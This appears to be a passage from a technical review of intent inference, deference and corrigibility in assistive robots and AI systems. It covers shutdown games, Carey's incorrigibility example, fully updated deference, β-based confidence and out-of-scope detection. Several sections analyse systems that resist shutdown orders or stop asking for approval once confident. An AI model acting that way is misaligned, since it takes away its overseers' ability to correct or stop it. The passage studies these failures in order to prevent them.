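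### A test for missing features

The same theory gives the robot a way to check its features. In the simulations, the robot obeyed the first ten orders. For each one, it found the weights that best explained that order alone and checked whether the ordered action was optimal under them. With the right features, it should nearly always be. If too many orders failed the check, the robot kept obeying permanently. Otherwise, it started acting on its own estimates. When features were missing, this robot did better than one that didn't run the check, and it did just as well when none were missing.

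The test works best when the robot has few features compared with the number of actions. With ten actions and a single feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values can be optimal, so about eight in ten orders will fail the test if the person's orders depend entirely on other things. But when the ten actions differ in nine or more unrelated features, each is optimal for some set of weights, so every order passes. A robot with ten features would pass its own test even if the person cared about twelve. Adding features to make a robot more obedient therefore also weakens the test.

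### Carey's objection

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) argues that a shutdown order should work even if the system's designers have made serious mistakes. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the kind of assistance game that the off-switch game is based on.

Carey's example has a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The system has a 10% chance of having a faulty reward function, in which a sign error turns the −50 into +54. In 5% of cases, the system is faulty and the risky action is harmful. The system then takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. These cases contribute −2.5 to the expected value. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the total would be −0.6.

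Letting the person order a shutdown partway through doesn't help if the system decides whether to obey, because the faulty system calculates that continuing is worth far more than stopping. Carey compares this with a system that has a fixed rule to shut down when ordered, so the person can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the system starts the risky one. The system works with probability 0.9 and then earns 1, while a faulty system earns 0, so the expected value is 0.9.

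Carey chose these numbers to illustrate the point, and they don't measure how often real systems have such faults. The fixed rule does better here because the fault affects the reward function, not the rule. A fault in the rule would reverse the comparison. Carey argues that the rule can be small and simple enough to verify, whereas a system that relies on inference needs a correct reward function, starting belief and list of actions.

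Carey also gives a counterexample to the test for missing features. Suppose the system's model treats a better action and a worse one as the same action, and the person always orders the better one. The system predicts every order correctly and passes the test, but carries out the worse action every time. The test can detect missing features, but not a mistake in how the system represents actions. According to Carey, a system that handles only some kinds of misspecification will still resist correction when it has another kind.

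As a remedy, Carey proposes a small, verified module that watches for shutdown commands and can override the rest of the system. Even if its reward function is wrong, the system should have a small incentive to keep the module and no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it. Carey thinks such a design is feasible within CIRL but doesn't provide one. Each of the simple reward adjustments Carey tries fails in at least one case.

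### When the system knows things the person doesn't

A complete set of intents doesn't guarantee deference either. The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption but still assumes a perfectly rational person and a shared objective.

In the paper's main example, a person asks an assistant to write code that deletes some files. The person knows whether their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

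| Operating system | Running old-style code | Running new-style code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which kind of code it has written. Their best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code, the person's best responses stay the same, but the average rises to 1.75 because old-style code now runs on version 1.0. The assistant then skips the question in half of all cases, even though it has the right objective and the person makes no mistakes.

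Giving the person more information can reduce deference further. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks. If the person sees the full number, the best joint strategy is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking, and the average value rises from 1 to 1.33. Garber and colleagues also prove that always deferring is among the best strategies if the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed. If it can communicate only part of this information, it may defer less than it would if it could communicate nothing.

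The shared payoff in the game is higher when the assistant skips the question, but Garber and colleagues caution that this payoff may not include everything the person cares about. If it leaves out something important, the best strategy in the game may be bad for the person.

### Should deference depend on inference?

One broad response to these problems is to improve the inference by including more possible intents, calibrating uncertainty better and adding a bias towards obedience. The other is to make the system defer regardless of what it has inferred.

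The main argument for independence comes from Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. It argues that uncertainty gives a system a reason to defer only while it can still learn something from the person. Once the system has learned all it can from watching people, that reason is gone, even if its conclusions are wrong. If it can predict reaching that point, it already has less reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a related limit, since the robot in their game gets information only from the person's decision.

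In *Updated deference is not a strong argument against the utility uncertainty approach to alignment*, Vendrov defends the use of uncertainty against the objection that a system will stop deferring once it becomes confident about a person's intent. Whether the objection matters depends largely on what the system ends up believing. The person loses little if the system has learned the true intent by the time it stops deferring. But if the true intent isn't among those the system considers, it stops deferring just as it settles on a wrong one.

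Christiano, commenting on Vendrov's essay, explains why many researchers still want deference to come from something other than uncertainty about intent. They expect that designers will get the starting belief wrong, or that people's behaviour won't be enough to identify what they value. Deference appeals to them because it could work without a learning procedure that eventually finds the right answer. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* adds that the system's formula for learning from people may be wrong. If designers treat that possibility as one more uncertainty for the formula to average over, the formula still determines what the system does.

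Adding an "unknown intent" to the set would help in the kitchen, where a 1.6% chance of a harmful outcome was enough. But the arm can't calculate the value of deferring unless someone decides how probable the unknown intent is, how harmful each action would be under it, and how a person who has it would behave. The unknown intent can also lose probability as evidence accumulates if its predictions are vague and a known intent happens to fit the person's movements fairly well.

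Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes the second approach. The system has five separate objectives, ranked in this order: deferring to the person, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Each has a weight, α₁ to α₅, and the weights differ enough that the task can't outweigh deference. Waiting for approval scores +1 on the first objective and acting without it scores −1, so acting costs 2α₁. If the task's value always lies between −B and B, the most that acting could gain elsewhere is 2α₃ for truthfulness, α₄ for reversibility and 2Bα₅ for the task. Waiting is therefore always better if

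α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

This condition doesn't depend on the system's belief about the person's intent. In the kitchen example, if B = 10, the task has a weight of 1, deference has a weight of 11, and the other three objectives are left out, acting scores −11 + 3 = −8 and waiting scores 11 + 2.85 = 13.85. The arm waits even if it is certain of the wrong intent. Nayebi shows that the result also holds for people who make mistakes and in games where each side has private information.

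Misspecification is still possible with this approach, but the designers have less to get right than everything a person might want. The system must recognize whether it has waited, whether the switch works and whether its statements are true. Nayebi proves that the probability of violating one of these conditions in a single step grows at most in proportion to the errors in the learned objectives and in planning.

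The guarantee for longer tasks is much weaker. It requires every safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest total score the five objectives can reach, where γ is the discount rate. One margin is smaller than α₄, and the largest total is more than four times α₄, so the requirement can hold only if γ is below 1/9. A system with a γ that low gives almost no weight to anything beyond the next step.

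Other recent proposals also loosen the link between deference and inferred intent:

- *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies any given goal so that the system accepts updates to it. The paper notes that the off-switch result applies only to a system that already tries to maximize a person's utility, which is itself an unsolved problem.
- *The Oversight Game* (2025) asks when a person with limited time should oversee a system, and doesn't try to learn the person's reward function.
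- *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the inference but has the person send an explicit shutdown command alongside their preferences.

Researchers still think uncertainty leads a system to defer to a person only under the original conditions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational person. It also cites Carey for the point that a system with a wrong starting belief can resist correction, even within the framework meant to prevent this.

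Nayebi proves that a system can accept every correction and still leave the person worse off, or benefit them while resisting correction. Nayebi can show that the five objectives benefit the person only by assuming that the person refuses any action they can expect to do worse than shutting down. That assumption is hard to meet when the person's intent is missing from the system's model. In Jonnavittula and Losey's drawer example, the person had no reason to stop the arm until the machine was already confident about the notepad. A system that waited for approval at every step would give them the chance to object earlier, but it would have to ask about every movement.

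## How a system can notice that no known intent fits

A belief only compares the known intents with each other, so it can't show that none of them fits. Detecting a missing intent requires an absolute measure of how well the best known intent explains what the person is doing. The main such measure in robotics is *situational confidence*. For each known intent, the system uses the person's actions to estimate β, which sets how closely those actions should follow the intent, instead of using a fixed value. A high estimate means the intent explains the actions well. If every estimate is low, the person's intent is probably missing from the set.

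### Estimating β

Zurek and colleagues derive an estimate for a person steering a robot arm. It depends on the number of time steps so far (t), the number of dimensions in each action (k) and the excess cost of the person's path under the intent. The excess cost, which Dragan and Srinivasa's predictor also uses, is how much higher the path's total cost will be than the best path's, even if the person finishes perfectly. It is 0 for a perfect path.

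Under the noisily rational model, the probability of the path depends on β approximately as follows:

P(path | intent, β) ∝ exp(−β × excess cost) × β^(tk/2)

The first factor favours a low β if the path is poor. The second favours a high β because the probabilities of all possible paths must sum to one. A high β concentrates the probability on paths close to the best one, so each of those paths gets a larger share. Describing the person's actions takes t × k numbers, and each contributes a factor of √β.

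The best estimate is the β that makes the observed path most probable. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative with respect to β to zero gives

tk / (2β) − excess cost = 0

β = tk / (2 × excess cost)

The t in the numerator corrects for the small errors that even a good operator accumulates over time. After ten steps of three-dimensional movement, an excess cost of 5 gives β = 30/10 = 3, and an excess cost of 30 gives β = 30/60 = 0.5.

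Zurek and colleagues then use the β of the most likely intent to divide control:

person's share = min(1, 1/β)

The machine contributes only if β is above 1. At β = 3, the person has one third of the control and the machine two thirds, while at β = 0.5 the person has all of it.

In the kitchen example, suppose that ten steps towards the cup have an excess cost of 5 under the cup intent and 60 under the bowl intent. Ten steps towards the sponge have an excess cost of 30 under the cup intent and 60 under the bowl intent.

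| Person steers towards | β for cup | β for bowl | Belief in cup, with β fixed at 1 | Person's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 3 | 0.25 | above 0.999999 | one third |
| Sponge | 0.5 | 0.25 | above 0.999999 | all |

The belief is nearly the same in both rows, but the estimates of β differ by a factor of six. In the second row, the odds for the cup are e^30, or about 10 trillion to 1. Using each goal's own β in the belief update would reduce them to 2^15, or about 33,000 to 1. That is still near certainty, so the system has to check β itself.

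The estimate of β depends on the units of the cost. If the designers measured distances in centimetres instead of metres, every excess cost would be 100 times larger and every β 100 times smaller, so the arm would hardly ever help. Bobu and colleagues note the same problem for costs with adjustable weights, where doubling all the weights and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged. They therefore fix the overall size of the weights and suggest using a few simulated paths to decide which values of β count as low.

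The estimate is also unreliable at the start of a movement. A single good push has almost no excess cost, so its β would be very large and the machine would take over at once. Zurek and colleagues prevent this by assuming in advance that high values of β are exponentially less likely, which adds a constant λ to the excess cost. With λ = 5, a person who steers perfectly in three dimensions has a β of 0.3 after one step and 3 after ten, and keeps full control for the first three steps.

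### Pushes and demonstrations

Situational confidence grew out of work on robots that predict where pedestrians will walk. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, adapted it to people who push a robot arm to correct its path. With a fixed β, a push meant to keep a cup upright can also change the arm's learned preference for staying near the table. Their method checks whether the push was an efficient way to change the features the robot knows about:

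β = k / (2 × excess effort)

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push. The excess effort is the squared size of the push minus the squared size of the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the only known feature is the distance from the table, a push straight down has little excess effort and a high β. A mostly sideways push could lower the arm just as far, but most of the effort would be wasted, so β would be low. This would suggest that the person was trying to change something else.

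To find out which values of β to expect, the researchers asked 12 people to correct an arm carrying a cup. They told each person which feature to correct: the distance from the table, the distance from the person's body or the cup's angle. They then computed β several times for each push, changing which features the robot's model included, so the same push could count as explained in one calculation and unexplained in another. β was close to 0 for unexplained pushes and significantly higher on average for explained ones (p = 0.0017). The values for explained pushes varied widely because some people pushed more efficiently than others.

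The robot uses these results to turn the β of a new push into a probability that the push concerns a known feature. It scales its learning from the push by this probability, so it hardly learns from a push that its known features can't explain.

In a second study, 12 people corrected the arm while it was learning. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each kind of error, the robot knew the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Each participant used both a robot with a fixed β and one that estimated it. When the feature was missing, the arm's path ended up significantly closer to the desired one with the estimated β than with the fixed β (p = 0.001). There was no significant difference when the feature was known (p = 0.9991).

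Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate that robot significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This is expected, because a robot that ignores a correction does no extra damage but still hasn't learned how to hold the cup.

The 2020 paper by Bobu and colleagues extended the method to complete demonstrations. Twelve people guided an arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's cost had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. The robot considered 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and kept a joint belief over all the pairs. Bobu and colleagues tested four situations:

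- **Known feature.** The participants kept the cup away from the laptop. Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the right weights with a high β. The other two came too close to the laptop, and they lowered the most likely β for the whole group from about 100 to about 1.
- **Missing feature.** The participants kept the cup away from their own body, which was not among the robot's features. The belief spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β, as it should.
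- **Missing feature that resembles a known one.** The instruction was the same, but the person was in a different place, and some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. For one of these, the robot was confident that the person cared about the laptop.
- **Known feature that is hard to demonstrate.** The participants kept the cup close to the table. The best path under the robot's cost drops to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration gave no clear answer, while all 12 together gave the right one with a reasonably high β.

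The last two situations show both kinds of error, failing to notice a missing intent and fitting a known one poorly. More demonstrations helped in both, although in the third situation the combined belief still leaned towards the laptop. A robot arm helping someone during a single reach can't collect 12 demonstrations before it has to act.

### Belief and confidence on an unknown goal

Zurek and colleagues used β to decide during a movement how much to help with it. They call their method confidence-aware shared autonomy and tested it on a simulated seven-jointed arm steered with eight keys. The system updated its estimates twice per second.

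In the first test, the arm followed an ideal path to a goal outside its intent set. The belief in one of the two known goals quickly rose to 1, so a rule that divides control according to belief would have left the person with no control. But β stayed so low for both known goals that the new method would have left the person in full control.

For the rest of the study, Zurek and colleagues used as their comparison a form of policy blending that divides control according to the arm's distance from the predicted goal. They chose this rule because it copes better with missing intents than a rule based on belief. It still failed when the path to the unknown goal passed close to a known goal. The machine took over and steered towards the known goal, and the person had to work against it.

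Eleven people then used the simulator. They moved the arm to a known goal, moved it to an unknown goal, and performed an unknown skill, pouring from a cup. They did each task with no assistance, with policy blending and with the new method. The researchers measured effort by the number of keys pressed and error by the distance from a path shown beforehand.

| Task | New method's results |
|---|---|
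| Known goal | Less effort and error than no assistance; no worse than policy blending |
| Unknown goal and pouring, before learning | Less effort (p = 0.0005) and error (p = 0.005) than policy blending; about the same as no assistance |
| Unknown goal, after learning | Less effort than no assistance, but no improvement in error |
| Pouring, after learning | Less effort and smoother movement than no assistance |

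Before the trials in the last two rows, each participant gave five demonstrations of each unknown task, and the system learned a cost function from them. The system's confidence in the new intent then rose during the movement, and it began to help.

Policy blending produced the smoothest movements in the pouring task, apparently because it forced people to the wrong goal and so prevented them from pouring. A test therefore needs to check whether the person reached their goal, not just how smoothly they moved.

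In the survey, participants rated all the methods poorly on the two unknown tasks, except the new method after learning. Before learning, the low β meant that people didn't have to fight the machine, but the task was still as hard as it would have been without assistance.

The pandemic kept the study's researchers from using a real arm, so participants steered a simulated one with a keyboard, which doesn't reproduce the difficulty of steering a real arm with a joystick. Most participants were young people with a technical background. Neither this study nor those by Bobu and colleagues measured how often a "missing intent" warning would be right in ordinary use.

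### Clumsy users, lookalike goals and flexible models

A clumsy person who wants the cup can have the same excess cost as a skilled person who wants the sponge. With t = 10, k = 3 and an excess cost of 30, both have a β of 0.5, and the robot arm gives both full control. This is right for the person who wants the sponge, but it leaves the clumsy person, who most needs help, without any. Zurek and colleagues found that their estimates tolerated some poor steering, but they warn that a very noisy operator with a known intent could appear to have a new one. The people such arms are meant for may have trouble steering. Belsare and colleagues, for instance, have in mind a user with a disability and a wheelchair-mounted arm.

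Watching for longer can help if the person's errors are random. Someone with a trembling hand strays to both sides but still brings the arm to the cup, while someone who wants the sponge moves the arm past the cup. This doesn't work if the errors are systematic, such as when the person always pulls to the left.

A missing intent can also look like a known one at first, as the drawer beside the notepad does in Jonnavittula and Losey's example. If the first ten steps have an excess cost of 1 for the notepad, β is 15 and the person keeps one fifteenth of the control. When the person turns towards the drawer, β is slow to fall because the formula averages over the whole path. At step 20, the excess cost would have to reach 30 before the person regained full control. The same averaging delays detection when a person's goal changes during the task.

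Shared control may make this worse. Zurek and colleagues calculate the cost for a goal from the arm's positions alone. Once the machine has most of the control, its own movement towards the notepad keeps the excess cost low, even while the person pushes the other way. A cost based on the person's inputs, like the one Farhadi and colleagues use for cursor movements, would show the disagreement sooner. In Zurek and colleagues' tests, β stayed low from the start, so the machine never gained control in this way.

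A third difficulty arises if the model is so flexible that some intent fits almost anything, which Bobu and colleagues consider perhaps the biggest limitation of their method. For example, if an arm has seven joints and the robot knows seven independent features, only one small push can produce a given set of changes in those features. Every push then has no excess effort, which makes β infinite. Bobu and colleagues avoid this by computing β for each feature separately, since people often change several features by accident. But a push meant to change two known features at once may then look inefficient for both. Milli and colleagues' test for missing features also becomes less effective as the number of features grows.

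Long lists of known intents cause a similar problem, because the system reports a missing intent only if *every* known intent fits badly. Suppose each wrong intent has a 2% chance of fitting well by accident, independently of the others. With two known intents, the system would fail to notice about 4% of missing intents. With 50, it would fail to notice about 64%. A longer list leaves out fewer intents, but it makes the remaining gaps harder to notice unless the designers set a stricter threshold. With a stricter threshold, the system would more often report a missing intent when someone is pursuing a known one clumsily.

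### Odd goals and poor execution

The trouble with clumsy users has a deeper cause, which is that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's skills and biases. A pair explains the person's behaviour if the planner, given that reward, produces exactly that behaviour.

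Any reward can be part of such a pair, because some planner will always turn it into the observed behaviour. For example, each of these explanations fits everything a person does:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces these actions regardless of the reward.
- The person gets a reward for exactly the actions they take, and the planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
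- The person gets a penalty for exactly the actions they take, and the planner always picks the worst action.

Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the three above contain little else, so they are among the simplest. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify the person's biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate or wine.

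Every realistic explanation also has a counterpart that reverses both the reward and the planner. The counterpart predicts the same behaviour and is about equally simple, but it implies that the person wants the opposite. More observation can't show which one is right, because the proof already assumes perfect knowledge of how the person behaves.

The proofs hold for any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, and support this with evidence about how complicated human biases are and how much people disagree about what is rational. They conclude that inferring what someone wants requires *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about people's rewards or planners that observation alone can't supply. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

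An assistive arm already relies on such assumptions. Its short list of goals excludes the possibility that the person just wants to make these exact pushes. Requiring β to be at least 0 excludes a negative β with a reversed cost, which would predict the same behaviour. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a low β still can't distinguish a missing intent from a wrong model of how the person acts. The noisily rational model is certainly wrong in some respects, since *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models.

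If a person's skill stays about the same from task to task, tasks with a known goal, as proposed in *Supervised Reward Inference*, can reveal the person's usual β. A β of 0.5 on a new task then suggests a missing intent if the person's usual β is 3, but ordinary clumsiness if it is usually 0.5. The comparison is less reliable if the person is tired or the new task is harder.

Designers can also model particular kinds of error. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming a person is rational can lead to worse inferences than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the starting belief. But if the system models someone's irrationality correctly, their irrational behaviour can reveal more about their goal than rational behaviour would. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in starting with a noisily rational planner and adjusting it to fit people who make systematic errors.

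*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a smaller version of the same ambiguity. It gives each feature its own β, which measures how carefully the person attended to that feature in their demonstrations. The probability of a demonstration depends only on the product of each feature's β and its weight. If the product is close to zero, either the person didn't care about the feature or they cared but didn't attend to it. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright might move it past a laptop at varying distances for either reason.

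Their system looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, judging the variation against simulated demonstrations in which the feature did or did not matter. A language model supplies a starting estimate of which features are likely to be relevant. The system then tells the person which features it is uncertain about and requests new demonstrations that take them into account. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, this recovered people's preferences significantly better than random requests did. But the system only considers features already on its list, so it can find ones that people neglected to demonstrate but not ones that the designers left out.

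What a person says can reveal a feature that isn't on the robot's list. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a person watches the robot and says what is wrong, for example "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model then judges whether the robot's current features cover the complaint and, if they don't, proposes a new one. This avoids much of the ambiguity of movement because the person names what they care about, but they have to notice the problem first.

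### Detecting out-of-scope requests

Dialogue researchers have studied missing intents for years, and they routinely measure error rates, which the robot studies do not. A banking assistant, for instance, sorts each request into one of a fixed list of intents, such as checking a balance. A request that fits none of them is called *out of scope*.

Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, compared several systems on CLINC150, a test with 4,500 requests that fit one of 150 intents and 1,000 that fit none. Two were classifiers trained on labelled examples, including out-of-scope requests. A third was a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which received only the list of intents and the option to answer "out of scope".

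| System | Out-of-scope requests missed | Accuracy on known intents |
|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 63.6% | 90.7% |
| RoBERTa, a fine-tuned neural network | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.4% | 89.2% |

The language model missed far fewer out-of-scope requests but raised more false alarms. The published scores imply that it rejected about 160 of the 4,500 valid requests, compared with about 11 for RoBERTa. Which is better therefore depends on how common out-of-scope requests are. If they made up 1% of 10,000 requests, the language model would catch about 86 of them and wrongly reject about 350 valid requests. RoBERTa would catch 58 and wrongly reject about 24. A system that hands control back after every alarm would interrupt people far more often if it used the language model. Rodrigues and Vas expect larger models to change these numbers. Conformal prediction can set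 a threshold that keeps one kind of error at a chosen rate, if new cases resemble those used for calibration.

The language model was also much slower than RoBERTa, taking 981 milliseconds for a typical request compared with 2.4 milliseconds. That delay is tolerable for many written requests, but it is too long for a robot arm that updates its estimates twice per second.

*A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) offers a close parallel to the contrast between belief and confidence. A small neural network turns each request into a list of 384 numbers, so that requests with similar meanings lie close together. The system groups the training examples of each known intent into two clusters, draws a boundary around each cluster, and rejects any new request that lies outside every boundary. Like β, this test measures how well the best-fitting known intent matches the request,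 regardless of how badly the others do.

They compared it with several methods, including one that rejects a request when the classifier's highest probability is low. That probability resembles a belief, because the probabilities of the known intents always sum to one. The table gives F1 scores for detecting out-of-scope requests. F1 combines the share of these requests that the system catches with the share of its rejections that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

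| Test | Share of intents known | Highest probability | Cluster boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 25% | 59.3 | 95.0 |
| CLINC150 | 75% | 63.9 | 87.1 |
| StackOverflow | 25% | 11.7 | 94.5 |
| StackOverflow | 75% | 37.9 | 75.6 |

The boundaries worked much better in every case, although their scores fell as the share of known intents rose. Xu and colleagues attribute the fall to the growing overlap in meaning between known and unknown requests, but part of it comes from how F1 is calculated. If all intents are equally common, a system that rejects every request scores 86 when a quarter of them are known, but only 40 when three quarters are. The scores of about 95 are therefore less impressive than they look, and the 87.1 is a strong result.

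Other evidence also suggests that longer lists of known intents make detection harder. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) found that every language model tested was better at detecting out-of-scope requests when it had fewer intents to choose from.

The system with boundaries was worse at recognizing the known intents. On CLINC150 with three quarters of the intents known, its average F1 score for them was 66.3, compared with 83.7 for the method based on the highest probability. Xu and colleagues attribute the lower score to the small models that sort the accepted requests, and suggest replacing them. They also used examples of unknown intents to choose the width of the boundaries. The designers of a kitchen robot could do this only for intents they had thought of.

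Requests that resemble a known intent remain the hardest to detect, just as the drawer is hard to detect beside the notepad. Xu and colleagues note that existing methods easily mistake such requests for the known intent. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) develops an approach that saves time by consulting a large language model only when a fast classifier is uncertain. This approach has the same weakness, because if the classifier confidently assigns an unknown request to a known intent, the request never reaches the language model.

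## When the intent changes during the task

A person who has steered halfway to the cup may decide they want the bowl instead. The arm's model includes both goals, so no intent is missing. But the belief update described so far assumes the person has had the same goal since the first push, so it keeps counting the old pushes as evidence of what they want now.

Suppose, as before, that each push towards the cup triples the odds that the person wants it, so ten pushes raise the odds from even to 59,049 to 1. If the person then decides on the bowl, each push towards it divides those odds by 3. Ten pushes bring the belief in the cup back to 0.5, and an eleventh makes the bowl more likely. For most of that time, a machine that blends commands by confidence pulls the arm towards the cup.

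### Letting the goal change in the model

The standard repair adds a step before each Bayes update. It assumes that between two updates the person changes their goal with probability Δ (delta), and is equally likely to switch to any of the other goals. With n goals, the added step is

belief before the push = (1 − Δ) × old belief in this goal + Δ/(n − 1) × old belief in all the others

The result then takes the place of the old belief in the Bayes update.

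With two goals and Δ = 0.1, the added step moves a tenth of each goal's probability to the other goal. So the odds for the cup can't exceed 9 to 1 when the next push arrives, however long the person has steered towards it.

Ten pushes towards the cup now give a belief in the cup of 0.948 instead of 0.99998. When the person turns towards the bowl, the added step lowers this belief to 0.858, and the first push lowers it to 0.669. A second push lowers it to 0.367, so the bowl becomes the more likely goal after two pushes instead of eleven.

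| Δ | Belief in cup after ten pushes towards it | After one push towards the bowl | Pushes until the bowl is the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99998 | 0.99995 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.956 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.948 | 0.669 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.791 | 0.296 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

A high Δ makes the system react quickly but discards useful history. At Δ = 0.5, the added step resets the belief to 0.5 every time, so only the latest push counts. If that push was a slip of the hand, the arm moves towards the bowl. A low Δ makes slips less likely to redirect the arm, but the system takes longer to drop the old goal when the intent changes.

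Δ is a probability per update, so the average time a goal is assumed to last also depends on how often the system updates. At Δ = 0.1, that average is ten updates, which take five seconds at two updates per second but half a second at 20 updates per second.

### Trials with changed goals

In *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, Jain and Argall (2018) built this step into a robot arm's goal inference, with Δ = 0.1. One version of their filter used only the hand's distance from each goal, and the other also used the direction of the person's joystick input. The arm helped only when the most probable goal led the next one by at least 30 percentage points. In the kitchen example, such an arm would still be helping towards the cup after one push towards the bowl, would stop helping after the second, and would help towards the bowl after the third.

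Jain and Argall asked twelve people who had never used a robot arm to steer one through four tasks. In one extra trial per task, the participants changed their goal partway. The study compared Jain and Argall's filter with Dragan and Srinivasa's predictor, which judges each goal by how inefficient the person's route would be for reaching it and has no transition step to account for a change of goal. When people kept their goal, that predictor identified it fastest. When they changed it, the predictor often gave a high probability to the wrong goal. In these trials, the version of the filter that used joystick direction did significantly better on a score that penalizes confident errors (p < 0.01), but it did not identify the right goal significantly more often.

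The filter was slower to start helping when people changed their goal. People still finished the tasks significantly faster with either version than when they steered without help (p < 0.001).

In a separate test, 12 people watched 30 recorded arm movements and named the object they thought the arm was heading for. They were right less often in the eight recordings where the goal changed, but they didn't spend more time unsure. The same was true of every algorithm, so a rise in uncertainty would have been a poor way to detect the changes.

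Jain (2019), in *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics*, repeated the steering study with 24 people without motor impairments and six with spinal cord injury, muscular dystrophy or cerebral palsy. Half of each group used a joystick, and the others used a sip-and-puff device, which a person controls by breathing in or out through a tube. The predictor without a transition step could not recover after the goal changed. The distance-only filter used the same kind of evidence but did better in these trials, which suggests that the transition step itself helped.

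For the three impaired participants who used a joystick, the full filter did better than the older predictor, but the difference was not statistically significant. Jain found that their goals could be harder to infer than those of people using the simpler device, perhaps because limited hand movement or tremor made the joystick signals noisy. Noise makes it harder to tell a slip from a change of goal. Predictions were significantly worse when Jain used a β fitted to someone else than with their own (p < 0.001). Neither study varied Δ, so they don't show how much the choice of 0.1 mattered.

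### Controls that can't reach the other goal

A slow belief can hold a person to their old goal, and so can controls whose effect depends on the system's belief. In *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*, Jeon, Losey and Sadigh (2020) trained a neural network to translate a few joystick directions into movements of a whole arm, based partly on that belief. In their simulations, there were two coffee cups and the person could only push left or right. While the system was unsure which cup the person wanted, left and right chose between them. Once it was confident, the same pushes adjusted the grasp, from the top of the cup to its side.

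The simulated users then changed which cup they wanted after a set number of steps. If they did so late, they couldn't get the arm away from the wrong cup, because no push moved it towards the other one any more. The system also updated its belief from the translated movements, so the users couldn't give it evidence of their new goal.

Jeon and colleagues fixed this by changing what the network learns to minimize:

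loss = (error in reproducing demonstrated movements)² − λ × entropy of the reachable goals

The entropy is high if, in a given situation, different joystick inputs lead to different goals, and zero if they all lead to the same one. λ sets how much accuracy training can give up to keep other goals reachable. With this term, the simulated users could switch cups even after the system had become confident. But these users steered almost perfectly once they had changed their minds, and both cups were known goals, so we can infer little from this result about hesitant users or missing intents.

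### Deciding which past actions still count

A fixed Δ discounts all old evidence at the same rate, but some of it may still be relevant after the intent changes. If someone fetches berries for a smoothie and then decides to make a fruit parfait, the berries are still useful but the running blender isn't. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for sorting past actions this way. A robot and a person cook together, taking turns. The robot has a *goal bank* of every recipe the person might make and a *policy bank* of many action sequences for making them.

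The method works as follows:

1. The robot keeps up to three candidate histories. Each is a selection of the person's past actions that would all make sense for a single recipe.
2. When the person acts, the robot adds the action to every candidate history and checks whether the policy bank has a sequence containing all of its actions.
3. If at least one history passes this consistency test, the robot assumes that the goal is unchanged.
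4. If none passes, the robot infers a change. It returns to the full history and drops actions, starting with those that appear in the fewest recipes, until the rest fit some recipe together with the latest action.

The robot also chooses its actions so that the person reveals their goal sooner. It does the steps that many plausible recipes share and leaves the person the steps that differ between them.

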